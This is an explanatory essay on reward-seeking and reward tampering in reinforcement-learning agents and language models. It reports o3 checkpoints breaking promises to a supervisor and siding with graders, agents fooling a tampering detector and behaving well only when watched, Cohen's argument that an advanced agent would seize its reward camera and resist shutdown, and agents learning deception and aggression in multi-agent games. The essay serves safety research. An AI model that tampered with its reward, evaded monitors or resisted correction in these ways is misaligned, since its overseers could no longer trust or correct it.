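Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but only as a secondary value.

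### Agents that represent reward

Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. The writer Gwern had objected that reward is the target for many other algorithms, and the disagreement prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

A planner is the clearest case of an agent that might pursue reward itself, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so a representation of reward directly controls what it does. Even so, what it pursues depends on what its reward predictor has learned. If trash in the can always came before reward, the predictor may give a high score to trash in the can and none to pressing the button. If the predictor has also learned that the button produces the reward, pressing it gets a high score too, and the planner may press it without ever having tried it before. Turner's point about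 which thoughts training has strengthened is therefore much less reassuring for a planner.

An agent can also track reward if it receives reward as an observation, as AdA does. Such an agent can learn to repeat actions that were just rewarded and drop those that weren't, which is useful in almost any task.

Varied training may favor general strategies such as thinking about reward. Turner concedes that if an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could strengthen its thinking about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen a habit that helps just with mazes.

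To see how this could happen, take an invented world in which coins bring a reward of 1 in 90% of episodes and gems do so in the other 10%. A panel on the wall always shows which. An agent that always collects coins averages 0.9, and one that follows the panel averages 1.0. If the agent follows the panel in a fraction p of episodes, its expected reward is 0.9 + 0.1p, and the policy gradient raises the log-odds of following the panel at a rate proportional to

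0.1 · p(1 − p)

This is always positive, so training favors following the panel, but it is tiny when p is tiny. An agent that starts out following the panel in 0.1% of episodes takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. An agent that never follows the panel doesn't learn that following it earns more reward.

An agent that follows the panel may have learned to fetch whatever the panel shows rather than to seek reward, much as XLand's agents learned to satisfy the goal in their input. But if the panel is wrong in 5% of episodes, and the agent sees its reward and gets several tries, the best policy is to trust the panel at first and switch if no reward arrives. Errors in the designer's signals therefore make it worthwhile for the agent to rely on the reward instead. If the panel is never wrong, training can't distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that does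 what the panel shows.

### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts both sides of the dispute into one framework. In this model, a motivation gains influence over an agent's behavior to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. How likely the motivation was to form also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the first factor to evidence in Bayesian reasoning and the second to prior probability.

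Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and for scoring well with a learned reward model. An agent that only wants to write correct code gets less than the maximum reward, because it fails any test that is itself mistaken. A reward-seeker passes those tests too. So does a schemer, their term for an agent that wants something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and gets high reward so that its developers will deploy it. A mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, can also get the maximum reward if the motivations have the right strengths. The agents that get the maximum reward could behave identically in training and very differently afterward.

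They give a reason to expect training to favor general motivations over mixtures of narrow ones. When the agent meets a new kind of task, none of its habits fit, but it may be able to work out what would earn reward. If it does, training strengthens the motivation that led it to do so. But they point out that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one narrow motivation for each would be enough.

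XLand trained its agent in simulation on millions of tasks, but all the rewards came from one goal language, and the agent always received its goal accurately. On every task, satisfying that goal therefore earned as much reward as seeking reward itself. A more general agent would need rewards for work that no such language can describe, and its rewards would probably fail to match its goals more often.

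The model assumes that which motivations survive depends mainly on behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the order of events could matter more. For example, an agent that is penalized early on for a clumsy form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that the model's most important omission is how an agent's own reflection could change its motivations.

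### A toy scaling law

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about varied tasks into a mathematical model. In each environment the agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

J = p · S + (1 − p) · L

where S is its average reward when it reasons about reward and L is its average when it doesn't. Both averages improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the agent uses that approach. What the agent learns in one environment also carries over to others, to a degree that the modeler can set.

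In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a skill specific to that environment if it earns more reward from the start and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts out no better but improves much faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if it transfers well between them and local skills do not, because practice in each environment then improves reward-seeking in the others too.

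The main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more environments are needed for it to dominate by the end. Making it ten times rarer at the start multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor. The pattern also held in simulations with between 1 and 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and similarity. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations were rescaled to keep them manageable.

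The model favors reward-seeking largely by assumption. Its simulations assume that reward-seeking earns more on average and carries over at least as well as other skills. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. This objection is serious for a simulation-trained agent, which could likewise learn a general skill of satisfying its encoded goals. The post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the agent does think about reward. It proposes testing the model on small language models whose starting tendencies and skills researchers can set. For now, it offers a hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and some quantities to measure.

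### Experiments on language models

The best experiments so far use language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

To measure this, they changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style they associate with the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in earlier tests with only one party, models inferred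 that everyone else wanted the same thing.

They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly all the tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned toward the grader.

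Højmark and colleagues then studied four saved versions (checkpoints) of o3 from a part of its reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and results on the other two were mixed.

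They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading documents about what the grader rewarded. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
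|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to what they believed about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted one coding habit by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

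These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the invented documents could have changed the models in other ways. But the difference between early and late versions is hard to explain without some increase in reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later versions were better at learning from the documents or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the difference well.

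The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) found that o3 reasoned more and more about grading and oversight over the same part of its training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of this training was on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since on one task the model mentioned graders more while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Frequent cheating doesn't explain it either, because successful cheating stayed very rare in the training environments.

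Safety training reduced the share of answers that reasoned about graders and oversight from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had stopped thinking about graders and oversight or had only stopped writing about them.

The experiment closest to Turner's definition is in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026). The model gets a direct instruction to output one number and a hint that a different answer earns reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the finished product. It sometimes did so even when told that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. This looks like preferring reward to the task, but the model's reasoning was so convoluted that it was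 hard to tell how it understood the task. The experimenters also could not tell whether it pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### What changes without text

Before a language model receives any reward, it has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. It can therefore produce a thought like "the grader will probably check this" at the start of reinforcement learning, and if the thought helps it earn reward, training strengthens it. Turner has acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking in language models more likely than he did then.

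His original argument therefore fits a simulation-trained agent better. Such an agent starts with no concept of reward, so p in the toy model starts at or near zero, and the agent may learn to value other things before it discovers that a reward process exists. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first.

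But pretraining on text also gives a language model other motivations that can earn reward, such as trying to be helpful as a human assistant would. Mallen and Shlegeris note that these motivations still strongly influence today's models after reinforcement learning. A simulation-trained agent has no such motivations to compete with reward-seeking. So the absence of text probably delays reward-seeking, but could also make reward-seeking more dominant if it appears.

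How soon the agent discovers reward depends on the training setup. Agents in XLand learned very little about reward because the policy never observed it. An agent like AdA, which sees its reward and has to infer hidden rules, learns that there is a quantity worth tracking, as does an agent that trains by predicting reward. Neither would necessarily learn where the number comes from, but they could if its source were part of the simulated world, such as a supervisor pressing a button or a scoring program stored on a simulated computer. If the scoring had flaws, the agent would then earn more reward by studying how it works.

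It is harder for an agent to learn that rewards also change the agent itself. An agent whose memory is wiped after each two-minute episode has almost no way to notice this. An agent that keeps its memory while its weights change could notice that it increasingly does the things that earned reward. The continual learning that Silver and Sutton propose would provide this kind of evidence. An agent would need to know that rewards change it to behave well during training as a way of protecting its goals, but not to seek reward within an episode.

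Researchers would also need a different way to test for reward-seeking, because training on invented memos won't change the beliefs of an agent that can't read. They could instead give the agent a goal that conflicts with its reward signal and see which one it follows. But doing this often during training would teach it to follow the reward.

### Whether the answer matters for safety

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents modeled on the brain, argues that an agent can be indifferent to people whether or not it pursues reward itself. In the discussion under *Physics of RL*, he imagines an agent meant to improve someone's health, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the agent seeks reward itself, it might take control of its reward signal and get rid of anyone who could interfere. If it cares about the measurements instead,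 it isn't seeking reward in Turner's sense, but it might still force the person to exercise on pain of death.

The world of coins and gems partly supports Byrnes. Suppose a simulated person stands in the way, and walking around them takes ten extra steps. With γ = 0.99, the detour lowers the value of a coin from 1 to about 0.9. An agent would do better by knocking the person over, whether it wants coins, follows the panel or seeks reward.

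Now suppose the designers subtract 0.5 for knocking someone over. All three agents learn to walk around people. If they later work somewhere with no scoring, the reward-seeker has no reason to keep doing so once it realizes it isn't being scored, whereas the other two may have acquired a lasting aversion to knocking people over. The dispute therefore matters if designers can reward considerate behavior reliably enough for the agent to come to value it. Byrnes doubts that they can with any reward function now known, because the agent is more likely to learn to value whatever the reward function measures. Here, it might learn to value avoiding collisions with objects shaped like the simulator's people, which would not stop it from harming people in other ways.

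Mallen and Shlegeris expect reward-seekers to be easier to control than schemers, since reward-seekers may keep doing what earns reward if training continues after deployment, or if they think it might. Developers could also expose a reward-seeker by credibly offering it a high reward for harmful behavior. It would take the offer even if this led the developers to retrain it, but an agent that only wanted coins would have no reason to.

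## Incentives to tamper with the reward process

An agent tampers with its reward when it changes or corrupts the process that produces or delivers that reward. The CoastRunners boat did not do this, because it found an unintended way to score well without changing the game's scoring.

### From the world to the learning update

Suppose a robot cleans a hall. A ceiling camera photographs the floor, a program counts the dirty patches and turns the count into a reward, and a computer stores the reward. The learning algorithm later reads the stored reward and uses it to adjust the robot's weights.

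The robot could tamper with any part of this chain. It could hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, which would give the program false input. It could rewrite the program so that every picture counts as clean, or overwrite the stored number. It could also stop the learning algorithm from running, which would bring no extra reward but would protect its current behavior from change. Sweeping the dirt under a rug would be specification gaming rather than tampering, because the camera, program and memory would all still work as built.

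The reward process often includes people. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and might steer the user toward addictive games, because that makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy. The researchers expect tampering to be especially likely when the feedback depends on a large system that is hard to check. For example, an AI that runs a trading firm, with net profit as its reward, might subtly alter how the firm values its assets. The owners could discover this by selling everything, but they could not afford to do that often.

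Some routes to tampering already exist. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves inside the game. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. The paper also cites a 1954 experiment in which rats could stimulate their own pleasure centers by pressing a button, and soon pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

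### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box," which an agent could build around itself and its reward function to control all of the reward function's inputs. Those inputs would then show a perfect world, whatever was happening outside. An agent that relies on the same sensors would lose information that it may need, so the incentive is stronger if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, as with the cleaning robot and the ceiling camera.

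Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function itself. They analyze both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each action or quantity to whatever it affects. An agent can have an incentive to gain reward by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

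Their main example is a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = (diamond price) · (diamonds in goal area) + (rock price) · (rocks in goal area)

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but at first the reward is −1 for a diamond and 1 for a rock. If the agent walks past the user, the user swaps the two values. The agent can also flip the sign of either value itself by stepping on a tile. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. With the user's values, the agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step. If it sets both values to 1 and collects everything, it gets 3 per step, so an optimal standard agent does this.

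Current-reward-function optimization, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes this incentive. The agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. If qₜ stands for the prices in force at step t, an agent at step k maximizes

Σ R(sₜ; qₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; qₜ)

where the sums run over future steps. At the original prices, a plan to flip the diamond price and collect all three objects scores 2 − 1 = 1 per step. Collecting only the rocks scores 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the price.

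The agent may still resist correction. If it expects to follow the new prices after a change, it has a reason to prevent the change, so in the example it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans on the false assumption that its current reward function will govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the prices, and it ends up collecting diamonds. But it won't protect its reward function from accidents either. Both designs depend on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If it has other effects, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

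Neither design prevents input tampering, because the current reward function still relies on sensor readings. In a second grid world, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The highest-scoring plan is to cover the whole view with pictures and walk to the goal area. The reward function stays as the designers wrote it and gives this plan a high score both now and later.

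Bill Hibbard proposed basing the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has stuck pictures of diamonds on its camera lens can know that they are pictures, so it would earn no reward for them. But the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard because a learned world model stores them as numbers whose meaning can change with further training.

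Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, designers can combine these remedies so that neither kind of tampering helps the agent. They leave turning the designs into practical algorithms to later work. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work forever, since a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defenses.

### The box and the camera

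In their 2022 paper "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward," Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its inputs. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers have no trouble choosing what to measure. The agent could explain its past rewards as the number on the box or as the number the camera saw. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both explanations fit every reward so far, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

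The agent could test which explanation is right by holding a paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, because the computer calculates the reward from the camera's image, and this would rule out the first explanation. The agent would then know that it can get a reward of 1 without improving the world, and its best plan would be to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Scoring plans with the current reward function would not help, because this is input tampering.

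The argument rests on six assumptions. The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Turner argues that an agent can instead act on trained habits, without any idea of reward. Cohen replies that habits are not enough for an agent that keeps facing new tasks. If it gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it has to spend the first few working out how to score. AdA does something similar when it infers hidden rules, but XLand's earlier agents received their goals as an input, so they did not have to work out how to score.

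Another assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes running a test that gives up little reward when the result would be useful enough. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way, but he has designed one that does not. He has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts. It would tend to avoid unprecedented experiments, because some such model would predict a bad result.

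A third assumption is that the agent does not find the camera explanation far-fetched. Cohen accepts that this fails in chess, where "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than an explanation that involves the Earth, a computer and a way to interfere with it. But if an agent already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, the camera explanation adds little complexity.

Designers might try to rule out the explanation that reward is what the camera sees by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that cancels the reward. But "my reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" would also fit the new data. Cohen thinks it might be possible to make the camera explanation so complicated that the agent ignores it, and wants researchers to investigate this.

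The fourth assumption is that the agent loses little reward by running the test compared with what it could gain. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step and gives the camera explanation a 1% chance of being true. If it is true, the agent can take control of the camera and earn 1 per step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per step, so a test that loses 1 point of reward is worthwhile only if the agent looks more than 250 steps ahead. The test is therefore worthwhile with γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, but not with γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100.

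Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as he describes. But the time limit has to be secure, because an agent that cares only about the next hour might find a way to keep the hour from ending.

The fifth assumption is that the agent has some way to gain enough power to secure its reward. Cohen doubts that minor tampering would benefit the agent, because people would notice and switch it off. He suggests making this assumption false by sealing the agent in a room with an operator and ending its episode before the operator leaves. The agent could then help the outside world only through what the operator learned from it.

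Finally, the agent has to be able to beat people who try to stop it. Cohen does not think other AIs would be reliable guards, because they would have the same incentive to tamper and could accept an offer to secure their rewards as well. One of his interviewers objects that large groups of capable people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it would be hard.

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with people for all usable energy, use it to protect its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, and leave people none to survive on.

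This conclusion is much less certain than the claim that the agent would tamper. An agent that already expects almost the highest possible reward gains very little from further protection, so a small risk of failure could outweigh the benefit. But people who can switch the agent off also threaten its reward. The first four assumptions are enough to support the weaker conclusion that the agent would tamper if it expected to get away with it.

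### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training algorithm to avoid reinforcing tampering. The agent learns from a supervisor's approval of individual actions. Because the supervisor takes long-term consequences into account, the agent can maximize only immediate approval (a discount factor of γ = 0), which leaves it no reason to create opportunities to tamper later.

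At each step, the agent also draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The algorithm uses the answer only to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

For example, suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor scores working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it carries out, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favors tampering. If the agent instead draws the action it carries out separately from the action it asks about, it tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about. This adds 5 on average to both scores, so working averages 6 and tampering 5, the same difference as without tampering.

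Uesato and colleagues proved that this works in general, at least for the average update, if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. They tested it in REALab, a 3D simulator that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change its feedback by pushing or carrying the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and collect a large apple worth 10.

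| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

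Q-learning, unlike a policy gradient, learns a value for each action. The tampering measure counts accidental collisions with the blocks, which probably explains why even the agent whose reward was out of reach scored 6%.

Approval alone prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained this way mostly collected apples, but moved the blocks if they came across them on the way. Adding decoupling removed most of the remaining difference between these agents and the agent that could not tamper with its reward.

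The detector caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen in training. But an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A developer who watched only the alarms could have thought that the penalty was working.

Decoupled approval would be harder to use outside this experiment. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from a secure reward. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent might never take. The proof also fails if tampering raises the score of one action more than others. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. And an agent that depends on human approval can't easily learn strategies that people fail to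 recognize as good, which is the limit Silver and Sutton want to overcome.

### What a sealed simulator hides

Most simulators keep the reward process outside the simulated world, as Kumar and colleagues point out. An XLand agent could rearrange every object it could reach without affecting the code that scored it. This protects the reward during training, unless a bug gives the agent a way out. But it also means that training doesn't penalize tampering, because tampering never happens, and that tests in the same simulator can't show what the agent would do if it could reach its reward process. Its first opportunity to tamper may come after deployment, when it shares a world with the cameras, computers and people that evaluate its work.

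If developers freeze the agent's weights and stop giving it rewards, it has no active reward process to corrupt. But a planner with a learned reward predictor could still fool its own sensors. An agent that keeps learning after deployment needs a reward process in the real world.

An agent rewarded for the number of steps its user takes could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, as Byrnes (2025) notes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Ordinarily, a bad plan earns a low reward and the agent learns not to repeat it. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

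An agent might also tamper because it values something other than reward. Byrnes compares such an agent to people who avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect edits their brain's reward function to match their values. Similarly, Turner's trash-collecting robot might disconnect its reward button if it expected people to use the button to train it for a different job.

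Designers could put a reward process inside the simulator, as in REALab. Unlike in the real world, they could compare the true score with the score the agent received and detect every discrepancy. They could then penalize tampering or reject training methods that lead to it. But the agent would also learn that its reward has a source it can influence, and might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering the simulator includes.

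The agent might also learn to behave well only when someone is watching. Leike and colleagues built a grid world to test for this. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on a certain tile brings a penalty only when the supervisor is present, so an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to avoid the tile at other times. Penalties for tampering would have the same weakness if the agent could tell when they applied.

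### Evidence from language models

Language models working on programming tasks can often access their tests or scoring code. Some of the cheating that METR found in o3's RE-Bench runs was tampering, such as disabling the timer. The 30% rate in those runs includes other kinds of cheating, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of tampering. METR's 2026 figure of at least 16% also doesn't count edited tests or scorers separately.

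These rates do not apply directly to an agent that has never read about tests and scoring programs. The REALab results are more relevant because its standard agent learned from reward without any text, and still ended up tampering in 78% of episodes.

An agent can easily bump into a block and find that its reward changes, but editing a scoring program takes a long series of correct steps, which an agent acting at random would almost never complete. A simulation-trained agent would probably need practice with simulated computers before it could do this, and developers would have to provide that practice if they wanted the agent to do general computer work.

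## What training against other agents teaches

XLand's agents learned from one another as well as from the reward function, and a more general simulation-trained agent probably would too, because other learning agents are an easy source of new problems. Many of those problems involve beating an opponent, and the solutions include hiding information, denying rivals what they need and disabling them. There is much less evidence about whether an agent that has practiced this for billions of steps would treat people the same way.

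### Why an opponent is useful

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues imagine a solitaire version of Go in which one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

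The opponent also has to be about as strong as the agent. If an agent wins with probability p, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 in an even match but only about 0.01 when the agent wins 99% of its games. In that case the value function predicts nearly every result correctly, so the agent learns little. An agent that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, however good it gets. The copy also learns to exploit the agent's mistakes, so the agent earns more reward by correcting them.

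But self-play doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has learned to play rock loses to one that has learned paper, which loses to one that has learned scissors, and the agents can repeat this cycle forever. Agents in richer games can also cycle if they forget how to beat strategies they haven't met for a while, so designers usually make them play many past versions of themselves as well as the latest one. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect self-play to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but in Go and chess self-play kept producing new strategies.

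### What a zero-sum reward pays for

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent is rewarded as much for anything that lowers its opponent's return as for an equal improvement in its own play.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, so it gains 0.25 points per game on average. Training rewards the agent for finding habits like this in its opponent and for hiding its own. If players first have to walk around collecting rocks, papers or scissors in view of each other, an agent can also gain by starting to collect one thing and then switching, so it can learn to deceive without anyone writing a reward for deception.

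For the same reason, training rewards an agent for denying resources to its opponent. When an object helps the opponent, taking it away raises the agent's return even if the agent has no use for it.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example is a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in a physics simulator, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received any reward. After that, each hider got 1 per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers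 got the opposite. The only other reward was −10 for going too far outside the play area.

Nothing in the reward function mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents went through six stages of strategy:

| Stage | Episodes so far | New behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
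| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| 6 | Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter |

In a separate measurement of training speed, the standard setup took 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, which Baker and colleagues had expected to be the last. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the chasing and the forts, but not the box riding. Box riding works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was standing on a box it was holding.

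Packt Hub lists other ways the agents exploited the simulator, taken from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upward. Before the designers penalized leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running away with it.

The sequence depended on varied worlds. With one agent per team and no walls, it stopped after two stages, with the hiders carrying boxes as shields. It also depended on a value function that was given the state of the whole arena during training. Without that information, the agents never got past the third stage with the same amount of computing.

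A variant of the game produced more worrying behavior than the tricks with ramps and boxes. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and lost reward whenever a seeker ate one. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Agents rewarded for protecting something had learned to disable whoever might take it, before they could act. But the seekers' only role was to take the food, so the hiders had no reason to learn any other way of dealing with them.

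Baker and colleagues also tested whether the hide-and-seek agents' skills helped with five new tasks in the same simulator. They trained the agents further on each task and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. They had built shelters millions of times in the original game, but when the task was to build one around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch and reached the same final reward. The researchers think the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily.

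### Scarcity and aggression

Agents can also learn to attack each other in games that aren't zero-sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two players get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player brings no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

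After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most of these differences appeared early in training and lasted.

To see why, take an invented example in which two peaceful players equally share 0.1 apples per step. An agent that attacks spends 20 steps collecting nothing, so it loses 1 apple. Its rival then disappears for 50 steps, and the agent collects an extra 2.5 apples. If there were already more apples than one player could collect, removing the rival would gain the agent nothing.

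The attack gives up reward now for reward later, so whether it is worthwhile also depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward gained in this example is nearly twice the discounted reward lost, while with γ = 0.95 it is only about half. In the real experiment, agents that discounted the future less were also more aggressive, except when apples were very plentiful. This is a problem for designers of a general agent, who would want it to plan far ahead.

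Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive in Gathering, but they were more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the harder behavior in each game. Aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Wolves also hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was higher. Greater ability therefore made agents better at earning reward, whether that took aggression or cooperation.

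### When agents learned to cooperate

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, includes a game called Clean Up in which cooperation required a change to the reward. Players collect berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Suppose there are eight players, and one who stops to clean collects 1 fewer berry but gives everyone, including itself, an extra 0.5. If each player is rewarded only for its own berries, the cleaner loses 0.5 overall, although the group gains 3. If the players share all their rewards equally, the cleaner gains 0.375 instead.

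In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents with three learning algorithms for a billion steps each, with and without shared rewards. In Clean Up, only the agents that shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random.

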